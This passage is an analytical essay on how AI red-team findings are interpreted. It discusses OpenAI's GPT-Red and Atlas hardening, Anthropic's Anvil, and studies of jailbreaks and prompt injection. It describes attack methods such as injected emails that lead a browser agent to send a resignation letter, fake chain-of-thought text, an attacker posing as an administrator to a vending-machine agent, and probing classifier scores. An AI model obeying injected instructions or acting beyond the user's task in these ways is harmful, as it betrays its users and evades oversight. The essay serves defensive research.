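# What is lost when people stop interpreting red-team results for AI systems

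## What people do when they interpret a red-team finding

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails before others do. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. American military planners used red and blue teams during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to test the security of classified computer systems. Few people in AI knew the term before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but within a year it was widely used.

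In AI the target is usually a language model or a product built on one, and the attack is usually text. A tester may write a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The tester may also try prompt injection on an AI agent that reads email, hiding an instruction in a message to divert the agent from its user's request. When an attack works, the tester records a finding, which consists of the failure, the input that caused it and the system's response. The developer then makes a change, called the remediation, such as retraining the model or adding a filter.

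Before developers fix a problem found by red-teaming, someone interprets the finding. They work out whether it is real, how serious it is, what caused it and what it implies about the rest of the system. AI developers now hand a growing part of this work to AI models, which makes testing faster and broader but leaves fewer people reading the results. How much is lost depends on what those readers were contributing.

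### One finding, four possible causes

A hypothetical chatbot must not tell people how to make poisonous gas. When a tester asks in English which household products to mix, it refuses. The tester asks again in Faroese, the language of a small group of North Atlantic islands, and the test log contains a forbidden answer. Someone has to confirm that the failure is real, judge how serious it is, find the cause, decide how broad the fix should be, check that the fix works, and revise what the company believes about the chatbot, including whether it is fit for release.

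Confirmation comes first because possibly no one has read the answer. Large test runs are graded by a judge model, an AI model that scores results in place of a person. The judge may handle Faroese poorly. Perhaps the chatbot warned that two products are dangerous together, and the judge marked the attack a success because the answer named them. A Faroese speaker could check this in a minute. If the judge was wrong, it needs fixing and the chatbot doesn't. Retraining the chatbot on this "failure" would teach it to withhold a safety warning. All the judge's other verdicts in languages it handles badly would also be doubtful, including the passes.

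If the answer really is forbidden, a natural guess is that the model learned to refuse only from examples in English and a few other large languages. To check, the tester can ask about other forbidden topics in Faroese, and about gas in other small languages. If the model fails to refuse in all these cases, the repair is to add training examples in more languages. But the guess could easily be wrong. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Kumar, Zunger and colleagues, 2025), which describes work at Microsoft, reports that safety training done only in English carried over to other languages. Only a test would show whether it also carries over to a language as small as Faroese.

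The problem may be outside the model. Many products screen messages with a separate filter, and this one may work only in English. An engineer can test this by switching the filter off and repeating the English question. If the chatbot now answers, the filter was blocking the question in English, and the model wasn't refusing in either language. Retraining the model on Faroese examples would then fix one language and leave the product exposed in hundreds of others. The repair is a filter that covers more languages, or a translation step before the existing one, and probably some work on the model itself.

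Two reviewers can read the same translated answer about toxic gas and disagree about whether it breaks a rule, because a poison-control leaflet names the same products. If the policy forbids "instructions for making toxic gas" but doesn't mention warnings, engineers have no definite fix to build, and whoever owns the policy has to decide. This situation is common. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, write that a key challenge after a round of testing is determining which examples existing policies cover and whether those examples violate them. Where no policy applies, the company must choose between writing one and changing the behaviour it wants from the model.

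Severity is hard to judge. Kumar and colleagues point out that a team that has seen a harmful output still does not know how likely it is to recur, why it happened or how bad it is. The gas recipe may be in any encyclopedia, but the gap that let it through might also let through something much worse. OpenAI asks its outside testers to record a risk level with each finding and to explain how they chose it. Later readers can then dispute the tester's reasoning, which they could not do if the tester had written only "medium."

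How broad the fix should be depends on the cause and some judgement. A developer could block one sentence, one topic, everything risky in Faroese, or everything risky in any language with little training text. A fix that is too narrow leaves similar attacks open, and one that is too broad stops Faroese speakers from asking how to clean a bathroom. Ahmad and colleagues describe a real case from OpenAI's DALL-E image generators. Testers noticed that separate prompts that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures belonged to one category, which they called visual synonyms. In these prompts, the user asks for something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the defences before deployment.

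Someone then has to check the fix against variants of the attack and against harmless requests that should still get an answer. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each issue, rank it by risk, mitigate it and verify that the mitigation has not caused new problems. They call red teaming without these steps "performative". Microsoft's team describes repeated cycles of breaking and fixing. In the chatbot example, too, the first fix would most likely be partial.

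The last step, revising beliefs, is the easiest to skip, since by then the failure is gone. It can also be the most valuable. In two cases at OpenAI, a finding changed what people looked for next. Testers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in variants of Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. OpenAI then studied whether the model could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could decrypt it. Testers later found that GPT-4o, a newer model that can speak, would sometimes imitate the user's voice unprompted. The company treated this partly as a fraud risk and partly as a product defect, and built mitigations and new tests for it.

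### Which steps automation can take over

"Automated" can describe very different arrangements, which an older framework from engineering psychology helps distinguish. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a person does with a system into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each stage separately and to any degree. The framework is meant to help them choose which stages to automate and how far, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

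| Red-team step | Stage | What full automation looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Write attacks and record responses | Acquiring information | An AI model generates attacks and logs the results |
| Confirm the failure and judge its severity | Analysing | A judge model scores each response |
| Find the cause | Analysing | An AI model proposes an explanation and tests it |
| Choose the breadth of the fix | Deciding | A model or a fixed rule selects the repair |
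| Make the change | Acting | Software retrains the model or installs a filter |
| Check the fix | Acquiring and analysing again | The attacker and judge run against the changed system |
| Revise beliefs about the system | Analysing | An AI model writes the account of remaining risk |
| Decide on release | Deciding | A score above or below a threshold settles it |

In the field, "automated red teaming" means that an AI model writes the attacks and usually also judges whether they worked. This covers the first stage and part of the second. Most red teaming in the research literature is already automated. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, collected 228 red-team exercises and methods, and 190 of them were automated.

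A developer can go further and use the successful attacks for adversarial training, which trains a model to resist attacks that have worked on it. OpenAI's automated attacker supplies a loop of this kind. In the simplest version, people decide once, in advance, that whatever the judge marks as a success becomes training data. If the Faroese finding came from a training gap, this loop does roughly the right thing. If the cause was an English-only filter, the loop fixes only a symptom. If it was a grading error, the training makes the chatbot slightly worse. If it was an unclear policy, the loop settles the policy according to whatever interpretation the judge happened to apply, and nobody notices that there was a choice. A better loop could include a diagnostic step, and the argument would then depend on how good the diagnosis is.

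Most automated testing produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The number looks objective but needs a fair amount of interpretation. Feffer and colleagues launched 22,500 attacks at five target models, keeping the attacking model and its method fixed and varying only the written instructions. A judge model scored each response out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success. Against one target, GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general. The rate was about 5% when they named loss of life, or more specifically how to make the poison ricin. Somebody shown only the lower figure would think the model much safer than somebody shown only the higher one, though both figures describe the same model.

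Across all five targets, changing the domain of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, against 1.31 for changing the target model. Instructions with worked examples of harm succeeded 21.7% of the time, against 14.4% for those without. This comparison is weaker evidence because the examples were tied to particular instruction templates, of which there were only five. All of these results also depend on one judge model. The paper calls a success rate published without its instructions "uninterpretable", which seems right to the extent that these results hold. People wrote those instructions, so even a fully automated run involves some human judgement, but they exercised it before there were any results to interpret.

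### Three kinds of loss

When people stop interpreting red-team results, an organisation can lose findings, knowledge of their causes, or skills. It can lose one of these without losing the others, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the rest.

Findings are lost or misread when a judge model passes a harmful answer or condemns a harmless one and nobody catches it. Human review only partly prevents this. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than one should because it usually works. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a scale for measuring this tendency, notes that experts show it as well as novices. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (2026) describes a related error, failing to act because the system gave no alert. A reviewer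 who reads only the flagged results makes this error. Researchers long treated complacency and bias as separate problems, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), linked both to attention. It found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do most days for a safety reviewer with a long queue.

A company can fix every red-team finding without learning what caused it. For example, it might fix its chatbot so that it refuses harmful requests in Faroese, and pass the retest, without learning that its filter works only in English. It might then install the same filter in its next product. This loss is hard to measure because no error appears in any record. A sceptic could fairly say that it matters only if not knowing the cause eventually leads to a failure that testing misses.

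Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024) counts even partial automation of a task as disuse, and reports that skills based on thinking fade more than those based on physical routine. Diagnosing a model's failure is almost entirely thinking. The loss would also appear late, because an organisation can automate heavily and see no difference while it still employs the people who learned by reading findings.

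### What practitioners say interpretation adds

In *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), 17 people in or close to red teaming in China described their work. More than half had less than a year's experience. In their accounts, the work has four linked steps: hypothesising risks, designing tests, running them and proposing mitigations. One participant handled both the attacks and the proposed fixes. On an ordinary day, this person read about new threats, ran simulated attacks, analysed the results and sent suggested improvements to the departments concerned.

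Eleven of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the ones available, which they called inaccurate, low in performance or a poor match for their needs. One, who oversees AI-written comments on a social media platform, said that "some content cannot be accurately judged by automated tools" and needs manual review, because spotting the harm takes human thinking. Models have improved a good deal since those interviews, so the complaints about accuracy are dated. Another participant said that experts from different fields have to supply the first examples and principles in any area where no data yet exists, and that point is less dated. Some participants already welcomed automated help. One team used ChatGPT to turn scarce, convincing pieces of misinformation into many variants, and everyone on the team adopted the method.

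Kumar and colleagues, drawing on much wider experience, divide the work between automation and people in a similar way. Automation helps a team cover more of the possible risks, while specialist subjects, cultural context and emotional harm call for human judgement. They are describing their own department, which has some interest in that conclusion. At Microsoft, they write, the red team finds problems and product teams fix them. The red team therefore has to explain the cause of a problem to the product team. If the red team never worked out the cause, the product team receives only an input, an output and a score.

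A more radical complaint is that people had stopped interpreting well before machines took over. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way to think critically about a plan's assumptions before anyone commits to it, and that in AI it has shrunk to hunting for flaws in finished models. They would ask at the outset whether a problem needs AI at all, and would involve lawyers, managers and specialists as well as engineers. They argue from the history of the practice and don't measure what this broader version catches. Their argument does fit the interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) with 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty of them saw red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible inputs, to be judged by success rate, coverage and diversity. Nineteen tested only single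 prompts, not longer conversations. Most were academics and all had computer science backgrounds, so product teams may well think differently.

If that picture is accurate, automating the search for successful prompts loses little understanding, because the search was producing little. But automation may also entrench this narrow version of red teaming, because successful prompts are what a machine can count. Majumdar and colleagues think much of what is now called red teaming could be automated, and would keep people to question the design.

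### Slow, costly and uneven

Human red-teaming also has serious faults. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found no agreement on what the term meant, and wrote that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater". The later review of 228 exercises and methods found that engagements lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks, and that testers ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. Two human teams can examine the same system for the same harm in almost entirely different ways.

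People also interpret findings inside organisations that sometimes do not want them. One tester told Ren and colleagues how his team broke into the system behind a weather-prediction product and paused its sensors. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the architecture, and furious managers ordered the attacks to stop. Another participant worked through a government-supplied list of four to five thousand sensitive terms to check whether a chatbot would repeat them, which involved very little interpretation even though a person did it.

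Reading the output harms some readers. Participants described repetitive labelling of violent and pornographic material, mostly without professional support, and at one company managers had gradually moved the pornography work to women. Anyone who wants more human reading should say who will do it and under what conditions.

The plainest objection is the time and money involved. Ahmad and colleagues say that external red teaming takes a lot of both, and that its results describe the model at one moment and can go out of date when the model changes. They also expect fewer people to be qualified to judge the results, since it takes more expertise to tell how dangerous a more capable model's answer is. Their remedy is to turn human findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the ones testers had written, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check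 that the system refused or safely rewrote the bad ones. On this view, automated attacks free people for the areas where their time is most valuable. People may also miss failures that an automated attacker would find. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is still in English. An AI attacker can ask the gas question in Faroese and every other language it knows overnight. None of the teams in the Chinese interviews could do that, and most had fifteen members or fewer.

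## OpenAI's automated attacker and the training loop it feeds

OpenAI's main argument for automating attacks is that it needs more of them. It makes this argument most fully in *GPT-Red* (2026), a post announcing an AI model built to attack the company's other models. According to the post, human red-teaming is a bottleneck because it is slow and yields too few attacks to train on. The technical paper on the same system, also titled *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), explains that a model trained on a small collection of attacks soon fits the patterns in that collection and remains open to other kinds of attack. New abilities make the shortage worse, because every tool an AI agent can use gives attackers another place to hide an instruction.

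This is a convincing argument about writing attacks, but it has less to do with reading them. A company could let a machine write a million attacks and still pay people to study the few hundred that worked best.

### The loop behind the Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, the model views pages, clicks and types for the user, so anyone who can place text where the model will read it can try prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company attacks this agent and then retrains it.

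The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches, receives a score for each outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. This method suits the problem because a serious attack may take many steps, and its success can be judged only at the end.

The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent as if the agent had come across that text during a task, then returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from the public, so its attacker has information that a criminal would not.

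In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI reports that the attacker could steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

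OpenAI then uses successful attacks for adversarial training. It trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that beat the current version, and by December 2025 it had released one retrained agent to all Atlas users. The company also uses attack records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the model, and other safeguards around the model. This work matters for faults outside the model, such as the English-only filter in the Faroese example.

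OpenAI does not expect to finish the job. It compares prompt injection to online scams and thinks it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Training the attacker and the defenders together

With GPT-Red, OpenAI trained an attacker and a varied group of defender models at the same time, a method called self-play. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 product. One round goes as follows:

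1. The training software picks a defender, a task such as searching the web, a place where the attack may go, such as one search result, and a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, studies the responses and submits one.
3. Automatic checks throw out any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real outsider could not reach. An invalid attack earns nothing.
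4. The defender resumes its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing the user's original task.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models.

The defender's reward depends on its performance on the original task because a model that refused everything would be very hard to hijack but useless. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6, the product it later trained with GPT-Red's attacks, kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests.

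In early experiments with only one defender, GPT-Red often settled on a narrow group of tricks. Against several, it had to probe each model for its particular weakness, and an attack that beat one defender often failed on the others. Wallace and colleagues also saw the attack success rate rise and fall during training, as the defenders learned to resist one approach and the attacker moved to another.

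Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already supplied attacks for several products, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Comparing GPT-5.6 with its immediate predecessors therefore measures what the newest attacker added, not the effect of the whole programme.

### Beating human testers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers using scenarios from a public competition organised by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in which people wrote prompt injections against AI agents. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios, which differ from those in GPT-Red's training, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the humans.

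Some of that gap exists because GPT-Red could test drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write one attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test drafts too. Wallace and colleagues also warn in a footnote that GPT-Red is not universally better than people, who may come up with situations or kinds of attack that it does not. A contest with fixed scenarios measures little of that ability.

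An earlier comparison favoured humans. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a competition with more than 500 participants and found that, on a selected set of scenarios and defences, the humans collectively succeeded every time while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The human figure is generous because one success among hundreds of entrants was enough. The two comparisons also used different targets and attackers, so they don't show how far machines advanced in the nine months between them. Still, GPT-Red is clearly a strong attacker. Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, told *MIT Technology Review* that it is "very, very good at finding exactly what will work" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red*, 2026).

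OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a live product. Vendy, an AI agent from Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting Vendy to order something worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. Three goals on one machine are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live system. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were in testing when it announced the result.

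### One failure in 2,000

The most striking figures for GPT-5.6 concern direct prompt injection, in which a user writes a message to try to override higher-priority instructions, such as a developer's order never to reveal a password. Prompt injection here therefore covers more than hiding an instruction in an email.

One class of these attacks, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", imitates the private reasoning a model writes before it answers, so the target treats the planted text as its own thinking. An early version of GPT-Red found the technique, which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark, Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best product from four months earlier. Sol fails on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections.

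That is one success in 2,000 attempts, or 500 in a million. Real attempts don't all have the same independent chance of success, but if they did, an attacker would need about 1,400 tries for an even chance of getting through, which is not many for a program. The 500 successes might be unrelated flukes, or they might be one attack that works every time GPT-Red sends it. The two cases call for different responses, but the average is the same in both, so someone, or some program, has to look at the successes to tell which it is.

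OpenAI's other tests of the same model show much higher rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in August the company added results on indirect injections, the hidden kind that threaten Atlas, to its published safety results. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* gives a figure for GPT-Red's strongest attacks alone.

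| OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| Indirect injections | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Fake Chain-of-Thought | Below 10% | OpenAI |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Below 23% | The Next Web |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a task area kept out of training | From 11% to just under 50% | Wallace and colleagues |

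Indirect injections succeed roughly once in 27 attempts, about 75 times as often as direct ones. The last row shows the hardest of these tests, which is in some ways the most informative. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back whole datasets and every task in which an agent writes software. The model improved on all of this held-out material during training, so it had learned more than a list of known attacks. Some of the remaining failures are grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say prevent any model from scoring perfectly on some tests.

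None of these rates is the chance that a real user suffers a breach, because products have protections around the model that tests often leave out, and real attackers don't choose their methods in the same proportions as GPT-Red.

### A different attacker

If developers train and test a model with the same attacker, a low attack success rate partly measures how well the model has learned that attacker's habits, which other attackers may not share. A high rate still shows that the model is weak, but a low one is much less convincing evidence of strength.

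Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The success rate rose above 90% for most of them. Three of the defences relied on training against known attacks. For one of these, Meta-SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% when an automated search could revise its attacks in response to the model.

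They concluded that training on fixed or weak attacks does not generalise. Earlier research on image classifiers had found that training gave meaningful protection only when the attacks improved inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack included. GPT-Red's self-play follows this approach, and Nasr is an author of both papers, so OpenAI's team knew the criticism well. It is still uncertain how far the protection extends to attacks that GPT-Red does not produce.

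Training a model against one automated attacker can give it some protection against others. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a model on the strongest injections that an automated search found in 240 tries. They then tested it with the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which they hadn't used in training. With 800 attempts per task, the attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against their model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. They had also changed the training objective, so the stronger attacks account for only part of the improvement. OpenAI can still reasonably hope that its own training will help against unfamiliar attackers.

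Automated testing can miss weaknesses that a stronger attacker would find. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind study, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had teams of cooperating AI agents attack several models in 100 simulated tasks. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. When any of three weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every task for the first 150 attempts, so a developer with only those attackers would have recorded a perfect score. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack against itself, it resisted in 87% of tasks, and in 66% when the attackers could use their full budget of 320 attempts.

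Kurakin and colleagues tested no GPT models, and they switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. They also aimed their attacks at harmless but irrelevant actions, such as logging a blood-pressure reading during a tutoring task, so that a model could not pass just by recognising danger. Their percentages don't transfer to OpenAI's products, but the general point probably does, since GPT-5.6 will also face attackers stronger than the ones it trained against.

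Some outside evidence shows almost no improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 in resisting indirect prompt injection. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the benchmark to the security firm Gray Swan. The comparison appears in a report by Anthropic, whose own model came out best, so a sceptic might want someone else to repeat it.

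Gray Swan's results also reverse OpenAI's ranking of its models. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, the smaller GPT-5.6 versions do slightly better than Sol, with attacks succeeding 3.32% of the time on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark they do much worse than Sol, at 30.4% and 43.9% within 15 attempts. OpenAI's figures are averages over single attempts, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. Even so, a customer looking for the version most resistant to these attacks would pick Luna based on OpenAI's figures and Sol based on Gray Swan's.

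### Where people still come in

People make many of the decisions in OpenAI's loop, mostly before it runs. They choose the kinds of task, the goals and the reward rules, and they write the threat models, which specify what an attacker may see and change. In GPT-Red's training, for example, the attacker could usually alter one tool result or a few unprivileged files. If a real attacker can do more, the loop will not find the resulting failures, however long it runs.

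People also cover areas where GPT-Red is weak. It has had less training on attacks that unfold over a conversation, attacks in images, and jailbreaks. SiliconANGLE reports that human testers will keep working on the first two. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for jailbreaks and also brought in experts and outside testers. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, adds a mitigation and tests again.

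Fixes outside the model have to be made by engineers, but they can be more dependable than retraining. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine ways of keeping secrets from an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This remedy has limits, because a program can recognise a secret it has on file much more easily than an unwanted resignation letter. Somebody also has to notice that the problem can be solved outside the model before they can choose it.

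OpenAI has published least about why the attacks work. Wallace and colleagues read some of the attacks, named several classes, and noted that the more complex ones emerged late in training. Their explanation for Fake Chain-of-Thought is that the model mistakes planted text for its own reasoning. If that is right, a developer might look for a better way to mark the model's own text and expect other attacks that exploit the same confusion. But neither the paper nor the announcement describes an experiment to test the explanation, or any stage at which someone asks why an attack worked before it becomes training data. The Atlas post comes closer, since it describes using attack records to find weaknesses outside the model, but it doesn't specify who studies the records or how. OpenAI may well do more of this analysis than it has published.

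The paper contains a small example of what such reading can catch. A defender had instructions not to output emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grading code would have counted Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such requests as a common trick of their attackers. A person would probably say that the instruction was ambiguous and the grader was wrong, like the judge that labeled a safety warning as a recipe. A training loop that uses the grader's verdicts unchecked would instead teach the model to avoid Chinese whenever a developer bans emojis.

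OpenAI's researchers noticed the pattern, because they gathered attacks of this type into one of the benchmarks on which GPT-5.6 improved. That improvement may come partly from better resistance to attack and partly from familiarity with the grader's mistakes, and someone would have to read the answers to tell how much each contributed. In another test in the paper, OpenAI replayed the public competition's human attacks against GPT-5.6. The grader recorded one success, but a person who checked it found that the model had resisted.

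## Anthropic's Anvil compared with human testers

The success rates of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for human testers don't show whether they tried the same things. In November 2026 Anthropic announced Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that runs on its Claude models, and compared its results with those of people who had attacked the same kinds of safeguards. The comparison covered both success rates and whether Anvil and the people tried the same things.

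Anthropic built Anvil largely to save time, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西. Attackers can spend weeks or months looking for a way past a public model's protections, but Anthropic has only hours or days to test them before release. The company used to depend on outside contractors and on bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. One earlier bounty, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, meaning one that consistently gets past the safety measures on many topics. As the safeguards improved, human testers found it harder to discover anything serious in the time they had.

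### How Anvil searches

Much of what Anvil attacks is a layer of classifiers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes these as Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect particular policy violations as they happen. They do the same job as the separate filter in the Faroese example.

Anvil starts many independent Claude sessions, which probe the target model and its classifiers in parallel. Researchers can give the sessions starting strategies. Each session reads the target's replies and adjusts its next attempt, often over a long conversation. Unlike GPT-Red, Anvil relies mainly on Claude's general ability to reason and work through a task. Anthropic found that stronger Claude models usually broke through more often, so Anvil should improve with each new model.

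Anvil's tools probably matter too. Anthropic's best earlier system had no tools for probing the classifiers' scores or exploring complicated strategies. On a similar budget, it completed 75 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anvil completed 118.

The attacking Claude needs its own safeguards switched off. When Anthropic left them on, they stopped as many as 97% of the red-team sessions, usually at the first request. The safeguards make misuse harder, since a criminal can't simply ask the public version of Claude to do Anvil's job, but they also make the results hard for anyone outside Anthropic to reproduce.

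### Seven weeks against two days

In February 2026, Anthropic set a public target for January 2027, which was to have an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of its hundreds of bounty participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the target on October 6.

Anthropic took eight questions from bounties on its biological weapons classifiers and paired each with three generations of classifier that had protected real products. In each of the 24 pairings, it compared Anvil's result with the best human submission. Anvil found a more severe failure in 23 pairings and tied in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months between April and September.

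In one of the bounties, the human testers spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours on the eight questions but found a high-severity jailbreak for only one and weaker ones for three others. They apparently found none for the remaining four, so almost any real jailbreak would have won the comparison on those questions.

The 430 hours is people's combined working time, while the 24 to 48 hours is elapsed time with many sessions running at once, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A company with a release date cares about elapsed time, and Anvil's advantage there is very large. Its jailbreaks were also more severe on average for the same number of requests, so volume alone doesn't explain its success.

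The comparison favours people in that the human entry in each pairing is the best that anyone submitted. But Anvil probably has an advantage in access, because it can probe the classifiers' scores, while bounty participants normally have to infer what a classifier is doing from what it blocks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers made more sophisticated discoveries when they had deeper access, which included early prototypes of safeguards and models with varying levels of protection, down to none. A fairer comparison would give bounty participants the same tools as Anvil, though tools alone seem unlikely to close a gap this wide.

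Anthropic also compared universal jailbreaks, defined here as prompt templates that work on several questions with small changes. They deserve particular attention because they can expose a structural weakness in a classifier and an attacker can reuse them at scale. Anvil's three templates were more severe than the best two from human testers, both on average and in the worst case, but five templates are too few to generalise much from.

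Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) points out that nobody independent has validated the result, and that it covers one specific set of challenges. The result is also narrower than the original target, which covered chemical as well as biological weapons. Attacking a classifier also doesn't test the places where it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports such a gap, which even a perfect score for Anvil would not have exposed.

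The pairings measure severity but not variety. A system with one very damaging trick could have won all 24 against people who had found twenty milder ones.

### The strategies that only people used

Anthropic's researchers sampled the human testers' records and Anvil's to see how varied the attacks were. Claude summarised how each attack worked and sorted the summaries into 54 clusters of similar strategies.

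| Who used the strategy | Clusters | How the attacks scored |
|---|---|---|
| People and Anvil | 30 | Anvil's average was higher in 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median 0.65 |

Human testers used 48 of the 54 strategies and Anvil used 36. If Anthropic had relied on Anvil alone, a third of the strategies would have been missing from its records.

One could argue that Anthropic would lose little by giving up the variety of human attacks. The strategies that only people used were mostly weak, and when people and Anvil tried the same strategy, Anvil usually did it better. A safety team with two days before a release should spend them on attacks that cause serious failures. On this view, Anvil might even be right to leave out those weaker strategies.

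The median reveals little about the best of the 18 clusters, and a determined attacker will use the best. At least nine scored 0.38 or higher, and one strong strategy among them could matter more than all the others. The scores also depend on the classifiers Anthropic was running at the time, so an approach that scored poorly could do much better after a change to the classifier or the model behind it.

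The scores also combine the quality of a strategy with the skill of whoever carried it out. Anvil outscored people on 21 of the 30 strategies they shared, so some of the 18 human strategies may have scored 0.38 because people carried them out, and might score considerably higher if Anvil tried them. Anthropic could test this fairly easily, because Anvil already accepts starting strategies from researchers.

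If the starting strategies that researchers suggested included any of the 30 shared approaches, Anvil did not come up with those by itself, and the share of ideas that depended on people is larger than a third. Running Anvil once without suggestions would show how much larger the share is.

The case for keeping human ideas looks stronger than the case for dropping them, but it supports a much smaller human role than a seven-week bounty. A few inventive people could propose approaches for Anvil to develop. However, it is hard to know in advance who those people are. A bounty with hundreds of participants finds them by accident, and a small permanent team may soon start to think alike.

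These findings depend on how Claude sorted the approaches into clusters, and the number of clusters depends on how finely one divides them. Claude may have understated what people contributed by folding an unusual human approach into a familiar category, or overstated it by splitting one human approach into several. A strategy missing from the sample of Anvil's records could also appear in the rest of them. A specialist could check much of this by reading a few transcripts from each cluster, probably in less than a week. That seems worth doing before deciding whether to keep human testers.

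### Nine successes that did not count

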